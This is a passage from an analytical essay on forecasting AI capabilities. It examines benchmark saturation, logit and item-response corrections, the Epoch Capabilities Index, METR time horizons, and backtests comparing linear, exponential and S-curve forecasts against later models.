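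| Guessing floor of 25% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Together, the two faults make progress seem to accelerate for three years and then slow abruptly, though neither change reflects a change in AI. A forecaster in year 3 might choose a curve that bends upward, while a forecaster in year 4 might choose an S-curve that is about to flatten.

### How fast benchmarks saturate

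In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* discusses a chart in which no model had reached 40% by about March 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

The best score therefore rose by at most 32 points in the first 14 months and at least 34 in the next eight, so the monthly pace nearly doubled. In logits, the pace changed much less, from at most 1.7 a year to at least 2.2. But if faulty questions capped the achievable score at, say, 85%, the logit figures corrected for that cap would be at most 1.8 and at least 3.1, and the acceleration would again be large. Access to tools may explain part of the later gain.

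The choice of which benchmarks to chart also biases the trend. People lose interest in a test once models score above 90%, and few publish one on which every model scores zero, so the benchmarks charted at any time are mostly in the steep middle of their curves. In the example above, a chart that includes a test only while scores are between 10% and 90% always shows gains of 40 points a year, but the average gain over the full four years is 24 points a year.

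Test writers can also exaggerate the first gains through how they select questions. Phan and colleagues screened their questions against leading models and kept those that the models failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so a similar model would score slightly higher without being more capable.

### Correcting the scores of one benchmark

If the forecaster knows the guessing rate and the highest achievable score, the correction is simple. Epoch AI applies it to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems:

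corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate)

It sets negative results to zero. In the example with a 93% cap and no guessing, a raw score of 91.9% returns to 98.8%, and the logits again rise by 2.2 a year.

However, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the cap. If the true cap is 93% but the forecaster assumes 92%, the last year's rise becomes 4.3 logits, almost twice the true figure, while assuming 95% reduces it to 1.4 logits. The same benchmark can therefore appear to show acceleration or slowdown depending on the assumed cap, which most charts do not report.

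Random error in logits also grows near the maximum score. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.02 logits to a score of 50%, but 0.41 to a score of 98.5%. At 100%, the logit is infinite. A logit transform is most useful in the middle of the range, where the distortion is mildest.

### Item response theory

Psychologists face a similar problem when students take exams of different difficulty. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In the two-parameter model, the probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

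P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is ability and bⱼ is difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope aⱼ, called discrimination, measures how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Epoch AI uses this model to combine several mathematics benchmarks into one index.

The model also shows why a saturated test is uninformative. Each answer contributes a²P(1 − P) units of statistical information about ability, where a is the slope and P is the probability of a correct answer. With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 for a question an AI system has an even chance of answering correctly, but only 0.02 for one it answers correctly 98% of the time. It takes about 13 of the easy questions to provide as much information as one question with even odds.

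A benchmark's slope also affects how fast it saturates. If ability rises by g units a year, scores on a benchmark with slope a go from 10% to 90% in 4.4/(ag) years, so doubling the slope halves the time. Newer benchmarks may therefore saturate faster because their questions cover a narrower range of difficulty, even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

However, the method requires more data, because it uses results for individual questions, which developers often do not publish. It also makes stronger assumptions, namely that one number can describe ability and that every question follows the same type of curve.

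### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, so it needs only their overall scores. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that model m scores on benchmark b

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The paper fits all three to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, minimising the squared errors with a small penalty on extreme values. It leaves out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

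For example, the paper puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score about 92% and GPT-5 about 99.9%. On a harder one with a difficulty of 2.15 and the same slope, they would score about 10% and 88%. The same improvement adds 8 points on the easy test and 78 on the hard one. Even if GPT-4 had taken only the easy test and GPT-5 only the hard one, other models that took both would allow a comparison.

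The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with more convenient units.

Combining benchmarks has its own costs:

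- The basic formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%. The paper acknowledges that faulty questions and guessing can narrow the range, so those distortions can carry over into the index.
- The newest benchmarks have few high scores, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the underlying questions would be the same.
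- One number hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

Even so, a single capability number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains 81% of the variation on average.

### When a time horizon runs out of tasks

METR took a different route to a long scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, observes that ordinary benchmarks cannot meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. METR's tasks take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR models an AI system's chance of success as

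P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the system instead of the task. A better system has a larger h, and nothing in the formula stops h from growing.

However, METR needs tasks that the system completes about half the time to measure h well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems improved during 2025. METR released a larger suite in January 2026, but wrote that it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated". The suite had no task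 longer than 30 hours, and the warning about horizons above 16 hours followed in May.

Having many short tasks does not help measure a strong model's time horizon. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of attempts at tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information about its horizon. If every task had the same slope, those 82 tasks would provide about as much information as six or seven tasks that it completed half the time.

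Short tasks can bias the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

A few long tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to just over seven hours. Almost all of the change came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Errors in the recorded human completion times add to the uncertainty, since the longest times are likely to be overestimates. One rough correction lowers the best systems' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

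A saturated benchmark makes strong models look too similar. A time horizon near the length of the longest tasks in its suite can be too long, because it relies on a curve extended beyond most of the data. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was roughly ten times the 80% horizon in METR's original fit, and a little over four times in the altered fit. For a future system with an 80% horizon of 20 hours, the first ratio would imply a 50% horizon of about 200 hours, and the second would imply less than 90.

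Other task suites have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's model on problems it must solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the suite, so the estimate of its time horizon is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour.

Measuring time horizons at a higher success rate brings back the problem of a maximum score. METR (2026) explains that if 2% of tasks were broken, scores could level off at 98%, and every system's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

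METR's November 2026 update adds longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

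Longer tasks may also change what time horizons measure. METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's horizons, argue that there is no reason to expect the current relationship between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI to continue beyond the range of existing tasks. If there is another range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, as there is between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons would again exaggerate progress.

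### One trend on three scales

The best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line over long stretches, while time horizons have grown exponentially. These can be the same trend on two scales, because in METR's formula, ln h serves as the measure of ability, where h is the time horizon. If ability rises in a straight line, h must grow exponentially.

The two measures also track each other in practice. Comparing models that have both, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds

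time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which matches its estimated horizon, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, against METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

The paper estimates that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year. The table shows four years of progress at that rate, along with scores on the imaginary hard benchmark from earlier. That benchmark has a slope of 4, so a capability gain of 0.55 units a year raises its score by 2.2 logits a year, as in the first example.

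| Year | Capability, C | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.2% | 30 seconds |
| 1 | 1.60 | 10% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2.15 | 50% | 29 minutes |
| 3 | 2.70 | 90% | 3.6 hours |
| 4 | 3.25 | 98.8% | 28 hours |

Capability follows a straight line, the score follows an S-curve and the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, so the same progress looks linear, levelling off or exponential depending only on the column.

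Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives further reason to doubt that hours are the natural unit. They estimate each system's ability on METR's tasks, letting difficulty depend flexibly on how long a task takes humans. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own re-estimates of the horizons do. METR's horizons may therefore measure a general ability to pass its tasks, expressed in hours.

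The trend may be exponential because the time people need to solve a problem grows exponentially with its difficulty. If a problem one step harder takes a person several times as long, then steady improvement in the difficulty of problems AI can solve will appear as exponential growth when measured in hours of human work.

Taking hours as a direct measure of ability also has an odd consequence. METR's estimate for the best system rose from 2.3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By that measure, AI improved four times as much in those six months as in its entire previous history.

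The exponential trend is still a finding about AI progress, not a mere artefact. Neither METR's horizon estimates nor the ECI's capability estimates use release dates, so neither calculation guarantees that the results will rise at a steady rate over time. Hours also have a practical meaning that logits lack, since employers pay for time and want to know when AI can take on a week-long project. That advantage is smaller than it appears, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

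The choice of scale doesn't have to affect the forecast for a concrete milestone. The straight line in capability and the exponential in hours both reach a working month (167 hours) about 0.9 years after year 4. But the scale does matter when a forecaster draws a straight line by default. A straight line in hours through years 3 and 4 predicts a horizon of 52 hours for year 5, while a straight line in capability predicts 210 hours.

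The spacing of the ECI's units also depends on the assumed logistic shape. METR tried an alternative, the Cauchy curve, which is an S-curve that approaches its limits much more slowly. On that curve, going from 90% to 98.8% takes a gain in ability 7.5 times as large as going from 50% to 90%, so the steady progress in the table would look like a sharp acceleration. This alternative is extreme, and a logistic with one slope for all systems predicted held-out tasks best in METR's comparison. Still, a bend in the ECI is more convincing if it also appears under other reasonable curves. Finding the same bend in time horizons only partly confirms it, because both methods assume logistic curves and rely heavily on coding tasks.

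Converting between ECI scores and time horizons is risky beyond the range where both have data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% time horizons calculated from ECI scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The calculated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap shows that a horizon calculated from benchmark scores can be a poor guide to the length of real projects that AI can complete. It does not show that either measurement is wrong, because the companies measured messier research work.

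## Backtests on AI capability series

The ECI and the time horizon have no maximum, so forecasters can fit curves to them directly and test the forecasts on later models. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which is probably the most direct comparison of functional forms on AI data so far.

### Eight curves on four series

Two of the four series are the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with item response theory, one from questions in several mathematics tests and one from results on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

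The table lists the eight candidate curves from slowest to fastest implied growth. Here y is capability and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Can progress slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | Yes |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one bend placed by the data | Yes |
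| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | No |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | No |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

None of the eight curves levels off, and Epoch AI constrained the last five to only speed up. The comparison can therefore show whether progress has accelerated, but not how well an S-curve would have predicted it. A logistic curve might well have been as accurate as the accelerating curves, since it looks almost exponential until it nears its midpoint.

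The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Each later forecast added one observation to the data. The main score was the error over the next six months.

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One version includes only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turn the record into a daily series, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

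Epoch AI checked how secure each winner was by dropping one observation at a time (or, for the daily series, a tenth of the record) and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial to join the set. The check is a rough guide to which curves are close to the best, not a formal statistical test.

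### Which curves predicted best

The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In a September 2026 update with newer data, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 ECI points a year and the rest by 6.

But several faster-than-linear curves performed nearly as well on each of these series, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

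On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the acceleration doesn't appear on this benchmark because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

If the first explanation is right, the acceleration may not extend to every kind of work. The three series that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

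### Hindsight in the winning curve

The reasoning split relies on knowledge that no forecaster had at the time. The first ECI forecasts use data up to June 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. Fitting a line to reasoning models requires two points, and the second reasoning model to set an ECI record, o1, came out in December. Even if the fits use only earlier data, the idea of splitting the models came from seeing what happened later, which is a form of leakage.

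We can reconstruct what a forecaster might have predicted without that knowledge from Epoch AI's published scores. Five models set ECI records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The table shows three least-squares fits to their scores, extrapolated to August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The last column converts the errors into time horizons at five ECI points per doubling.

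| Fit to data up to June 2024 | ECI forecast for August 2025 | Equivalent error in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all five models | 131 | 13 times too low |
| Line through the last four | 143 | 2.6 times too low |
| Quadratic through all five | 157 | 2.7 times too high |

Leaving out one model changes the straight-line forecast by 12 points, almost a year of progress at the current pace. The quadratic comes about as close as the better line, but it implies that capabilities fell for several months after GPT-4, so its success is partly luck. (These are today's ECI values, which differ slightly from those available in 2024.)

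A straight line works much better after the break. A line fitted to the nine reasoning models that set records up to December 2025 predicts 160.7 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, so the line missed by 1.8 points, while a "no change" forecast of 155.1 would have missed by 7.4. This test covers only six months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran a similar hindcast from September 2024, chosen as a worst case because reasoning models were just arriving. The paper says that a straight line would have "slightly underestimated" the following year. The error looks larger when converted to hours. The paper also estimates that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. A forecast that missed this change would be 0.34 units too low after a year, which is a factor of 3.5 in the time horizon by the paper's own conversion.

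### Finding and dating a break

A forecaster can also estimate the date of a break from the data. Epoch AI did this in an earlier analysis of 17 record-setting models released up to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines and found that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year on 8 April 2024. The two lines fitted better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out.

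This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the fit required the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster progress, such a fit has to start the faster line too early. The two lines in Epoch AI's September update don't have to meet, and they are 4.7 points apart when the first reasoning models appear. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before those models appeared. A fit whose lines must meet would therefore tend to put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September 2024.

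Detecting a break as it happens is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that its method detected it within two to three months at moderate noise levels. But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

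If the pace of progress really doubled in one period out of five and the method always detected it, a false-alarm rate of 38% would mean that only about 40% of its alarms were correct. Applying the method to the real record, the paper found a 1.95-fold acceleration starting in April 2024, just below the twofold threshold for raising an alarm.

Correctly detecting one break does not show when the next will come. Epoch AI's forecast range allows for uncertainty in the trend line and for models that fall above or below it, but not for another change in pace. Only one clear break is on record, which is little basis for estimating how often breaks occur.

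### Predicting scores from compute and other benchmarks

Other backtests predict benchmark scores from training compute, release dates or results on other tests, usually by fitting a logistic curve to the score. Their success supports using logistic curves for scores, but gives little evidence about whether the underlying ability will level off.

Two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they predate reasoning models. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Its forecasts of the average score on a hard subset were off by about 6 percentage points when extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months at the current rate of growth. Its forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18 points on average. Averaging scores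 reduces the error because a lucky result on one task can offset an unlucky one on another.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted models' scores on difficult tasks from their scores on simpler benchmarks. They reduced the results of 77 models to three components that explained about 97% of the variation in scores, then fitted a logistic curve from these components to the score on each new task. In the main test, they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. Their predictions had much smaller errors than predictions from training compute, because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute.

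Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the usual fitting set. This is strong evidence that scores on simpler tests can predict scores on a harder one, but weaker evidence that the method can forecast the future, because it needs a new model's scores on the simpler tests first.

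Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, removed this requirement by forecasting the simpler measure too. They used two such measures, the main component of a model's benchmark scores and its Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers. They forecast each measure with a straight line and converted the result into a benchmark score with a logistic curve. They also forecast the score directly from compute or release date.

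They tested these methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, with an expanding window. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points, for the best models at each date or level of compute.

| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the main component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the lowest errors, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But in a separate test that included ordinary models, release date was the worst predictor of scores, because developers release weak and strong models at the same time.

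The ranking in the table is uncertain because few models were at the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues also didn't test a forecast that assumed no change, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from scores that had barely moved.

Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method to forecast a best score of 87% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a little too high. This is a reasonable result for a year-ahead forecast, especially since they had expected reasoning models to make their forecasts too low.

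### Newer tests with S-curves

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an S-curve, with a ceiling estimated from the data, to describe the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They defined this as the score that 98% of models at that compute do not exceed. They fitted the curve to open-weight (downloadable) models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months.

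If the S-curve is right, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve. The S-curve's advantage was modest, and the comparison included no curve that grows without limit. The tests also stayed within the range of compute already in the data, so they do not show how well the S-curve would predict larger models.

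The S-curve was stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, but scores on hard mathematics kept rising above it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3% to 94% over the span of their data. A ceiling estimated from the earlier models would have reflected the training methods then in use rather than a limit on models of that size.

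*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) comes closer to stacked logistics by fitting METR's time horizons with a model that combines two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The combined model fits past data better than METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous because the combined model has more parameters. The paper reports only in-sample errors, so the result is weak evidence of which curve would forecast better.

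The paper also says that its model assumes progress will plateau without another major breakthrough. The time horizon has kept growing rapidly since then and has not yet plateaued. The ceiling may be higher than the model assumed, or another breakthrough may have arrived, and a model of this kind can accommodate either explanation afterwards.

### Why the rankings are fragile

The tests cover very little time. Epoch AI published its report 22 months after the first ECI forecast, in June 2024, which is enough for only three six-month periods that do not overlap. The time horizon has four such periods and WeirdML has two. The expanding window produces many more forecasts, but they overlap heavily.

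The series are not independent either. The same few developers' models set the records in all of them, and FrontierMath questions count in both the ECI and the mathematics index. If one new training method improves both coding and mathematics, three series will bend at once, but all three bends will reflect a single event. The leave-one-out check does not correct for this, because dropping one model does not remove a change that affected every later model.

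Much of the evidence also comes from one organisation. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected AI systems and found that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Only seven systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of training compute, too few to compare curves that use compute with curves that use time.

Changing a measure can create a false break in a trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had tested on both its original task suite and the January 2026 replacement. A doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so joining old values for early models to new values for later ones would make progress appear to accelerate. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero. Epoch AI avoided the problem by using the new suite throughout, but it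 later switched its own index, the ECI, to a new statistical model in November 2026, which complicates comparisons between new scores and older forecasts.

Above all, six months is too short to distinguish most curves. Suppose one forecast has the ECI rising by a steady 14 points a year, while another has that pace increasing by 3 points each year. After six months they differ by only 0.4 points. The record-setting reasoning models typically fall about 1.2 points above or below Epoch AI's line, so a six-month test would rarely tell the two forecasts apart. The same is true of a curve whose pace falls by 3 points each year. After three years, the accelerating and slowing curves would each be 13.5 points from the straight line, equivalent to a factor of 6.5 in the time horizon.

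## Published AI forecasts that later data have tested

People who run a backtest already know what happened, which can influence the curves they choose. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. A few AI forecasts are now old enough to check against a year or more of later data, compared with the six-month windows in Epoch AI's backtests.

### METR's seven-month doubling

METR published its first time-horizon trend in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend, METR expected that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month. The best system at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. A working month is 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour, so the trend would reach that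 length in mid-2029.

METR also mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using four months for the faster one.

| System | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
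| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Best systems, November 2026 | About 40 hours | 7.9 hours | 37 hours |

The first two measurements come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older systems' time horizons on a larger set of tasks. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours. The last measurement is the working week that Faisal reports.

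The seven-month trend was too low every time, by a factor of 2 for GPT-5 and a factor of 5 by November 2026. The four-month trend was much closer, though the accuracy of its last forecast was partly luck, because METR's range of three to five months would have allowed forecasts from 18 to 123 hours and "a working week" is a rough figure.

Both forecasts are exponentials, so the difference comes from how much past data they use. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs, but here fitting the full record since 2019 gave a worse forecast than fitting only a handful of recent models.

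METR's revision in January 2026 left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the more recent ones:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks explain only a small part of the apparent speed-up. They steepened the trend by lowering the estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%, but the doubling time had already fallen from 196 to 109 days on the original tasks.

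The stated uncertainty was also too small. METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time on the original tasks was 162 to 223 days. A rise from one hour to 40 hours between February 2025 and November 2026 implies a doubling every 119 days. The interval allows for chance in the choice of tasks and in the systems' attempts at them, but not for a change in the trend.

### An S-curve past its inflection point

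In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took 15 record-setting models from METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons in minutes:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

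The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

The two measures weight errors differently. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 0.5 minutes instead of the measured 5.4, it is wrong by a factor of 11 but adds only 24 to the total squared error in minutes. A curve that gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 149 minutes instead of 173 is only 14% too low, yet it adds 576. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models and can fit earlier ones poorly.

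A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be near 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. METR had already published a higher estimate, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve, but it gave reason to doubt it.

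METR avoids logistic fits because early data contain very little information about the curve's ceiling, as the simulations illustrated. Common fitting methods also tend to underestimate the ceiling.

### Multiplying S-curves together

In their two-component model, Ge and colleagues multiply an S-curve for the base model, b, by a factor that depends on a second S-curve for reasoning, r:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

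The base component b and the reasoning component r are both logistic functions of the release date, and r is zero for models without reasoning. They are multiplied on the assumption that reasoning training makes a good base model much better but achieves little without one. In the fit, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning component was projected to pass its inflection point in June 2026.

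To show where such a model leads, they prove a theorem about a simpler product of k logistics, with inflection points spaced α apart (α must be at least 2):

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The growth rate of σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the growth rate of the whole product is

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each component contributes almost 1 to this sum long before its inflection point, one half at the inflection point, and almost nothing long afterwards. With three components whose inflection points are four time units apart, the growth rate starts at 3 and falls to 2 midway between the first and second inflection points, to 1 midway between the second and third, and close to 0 four units after the third.

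The theorem expresses this as bounds on f. Before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and the last it is roughly

exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²]

which has a growth rate of k − x/α, falling steadily from k to zero. After the last, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Progress therefore levels off unless new components arrive. As with stacked logistics, a regular supply of them would produce exponential growth over the long run.

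In the theorem's simple product, the growth rate can only fall, but it rises in METR's data. In the fitted model, the growth rate can rise for a while because the reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, starts at 1 and begins to grow only when reasoning models appear. The theorem therefore explains why a fixed set of components must eventually plateau, but it describes the recent record poorly.

On the same measure, this two-component model had an error of 204. Replacing its S-curves with exponentials raised the error to 2,875, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible within their model. This is weak support, because they fitted the exponential version to success rates on individual tasks rather than to this measure, so the large error reflects the fitting method as well as the type of curve. The exponential version reduces to METR's curve when γ₂ is close to zero, so it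 could have had an error of about 340 if they had fitted it to this measure.

### Scoring the curves on later models

The next table gives the absolute log errors for models released after those used to fit the S-curve. For the S-curve, the forecast is its ceiling of 3.4 hours. The two exponentials start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as before.

| System | S-curve | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
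|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| Best systems, November 2026 | 2.46 | 1.63 | 0.09 |

The S-curve was too low by a factor of 3.5 in February and almost 12 by November. But METR's long-run exponential did slightly worse than the S-curve on the first two models and moved ahead only from March 2026. Before then, the S-curve benefited from following the rapid growth of 2025 closely. (Its errors would be about 0.3 smaller if Ge and colleagues had used METR's new tasks, which gave several 2025 models longer horizons. The order in each row would stay the same.)

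The two-component model also forecast poorly. Its projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, when both put the horizon at four to five hours. If the base component had nearly levelled off by then, the horizon could at most double after the reasoning component's inflection point, to about 9 hours, far below the reported 40 hours.

### The critics' case and the Lindy rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists premature predictions that a trend would flatten. The S-curve paper comes first, followed by forecasts of solar power and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. He says anyone who predicts a plateau should either model what drives the trend, such as data centre construction and better algorithms, or admit ignorance and use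 Lindy's law.

The law's formula, *a*/(*a* + *t*), follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A trend that is *a* years old lasts at least *t* more years if that share is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the probability of this is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). In Alexander's example, a geyser is likely to erupt within the hour if a sign says it last erupted ten minutes ago, but very unlikely to if the sign says 100,000 years ago.

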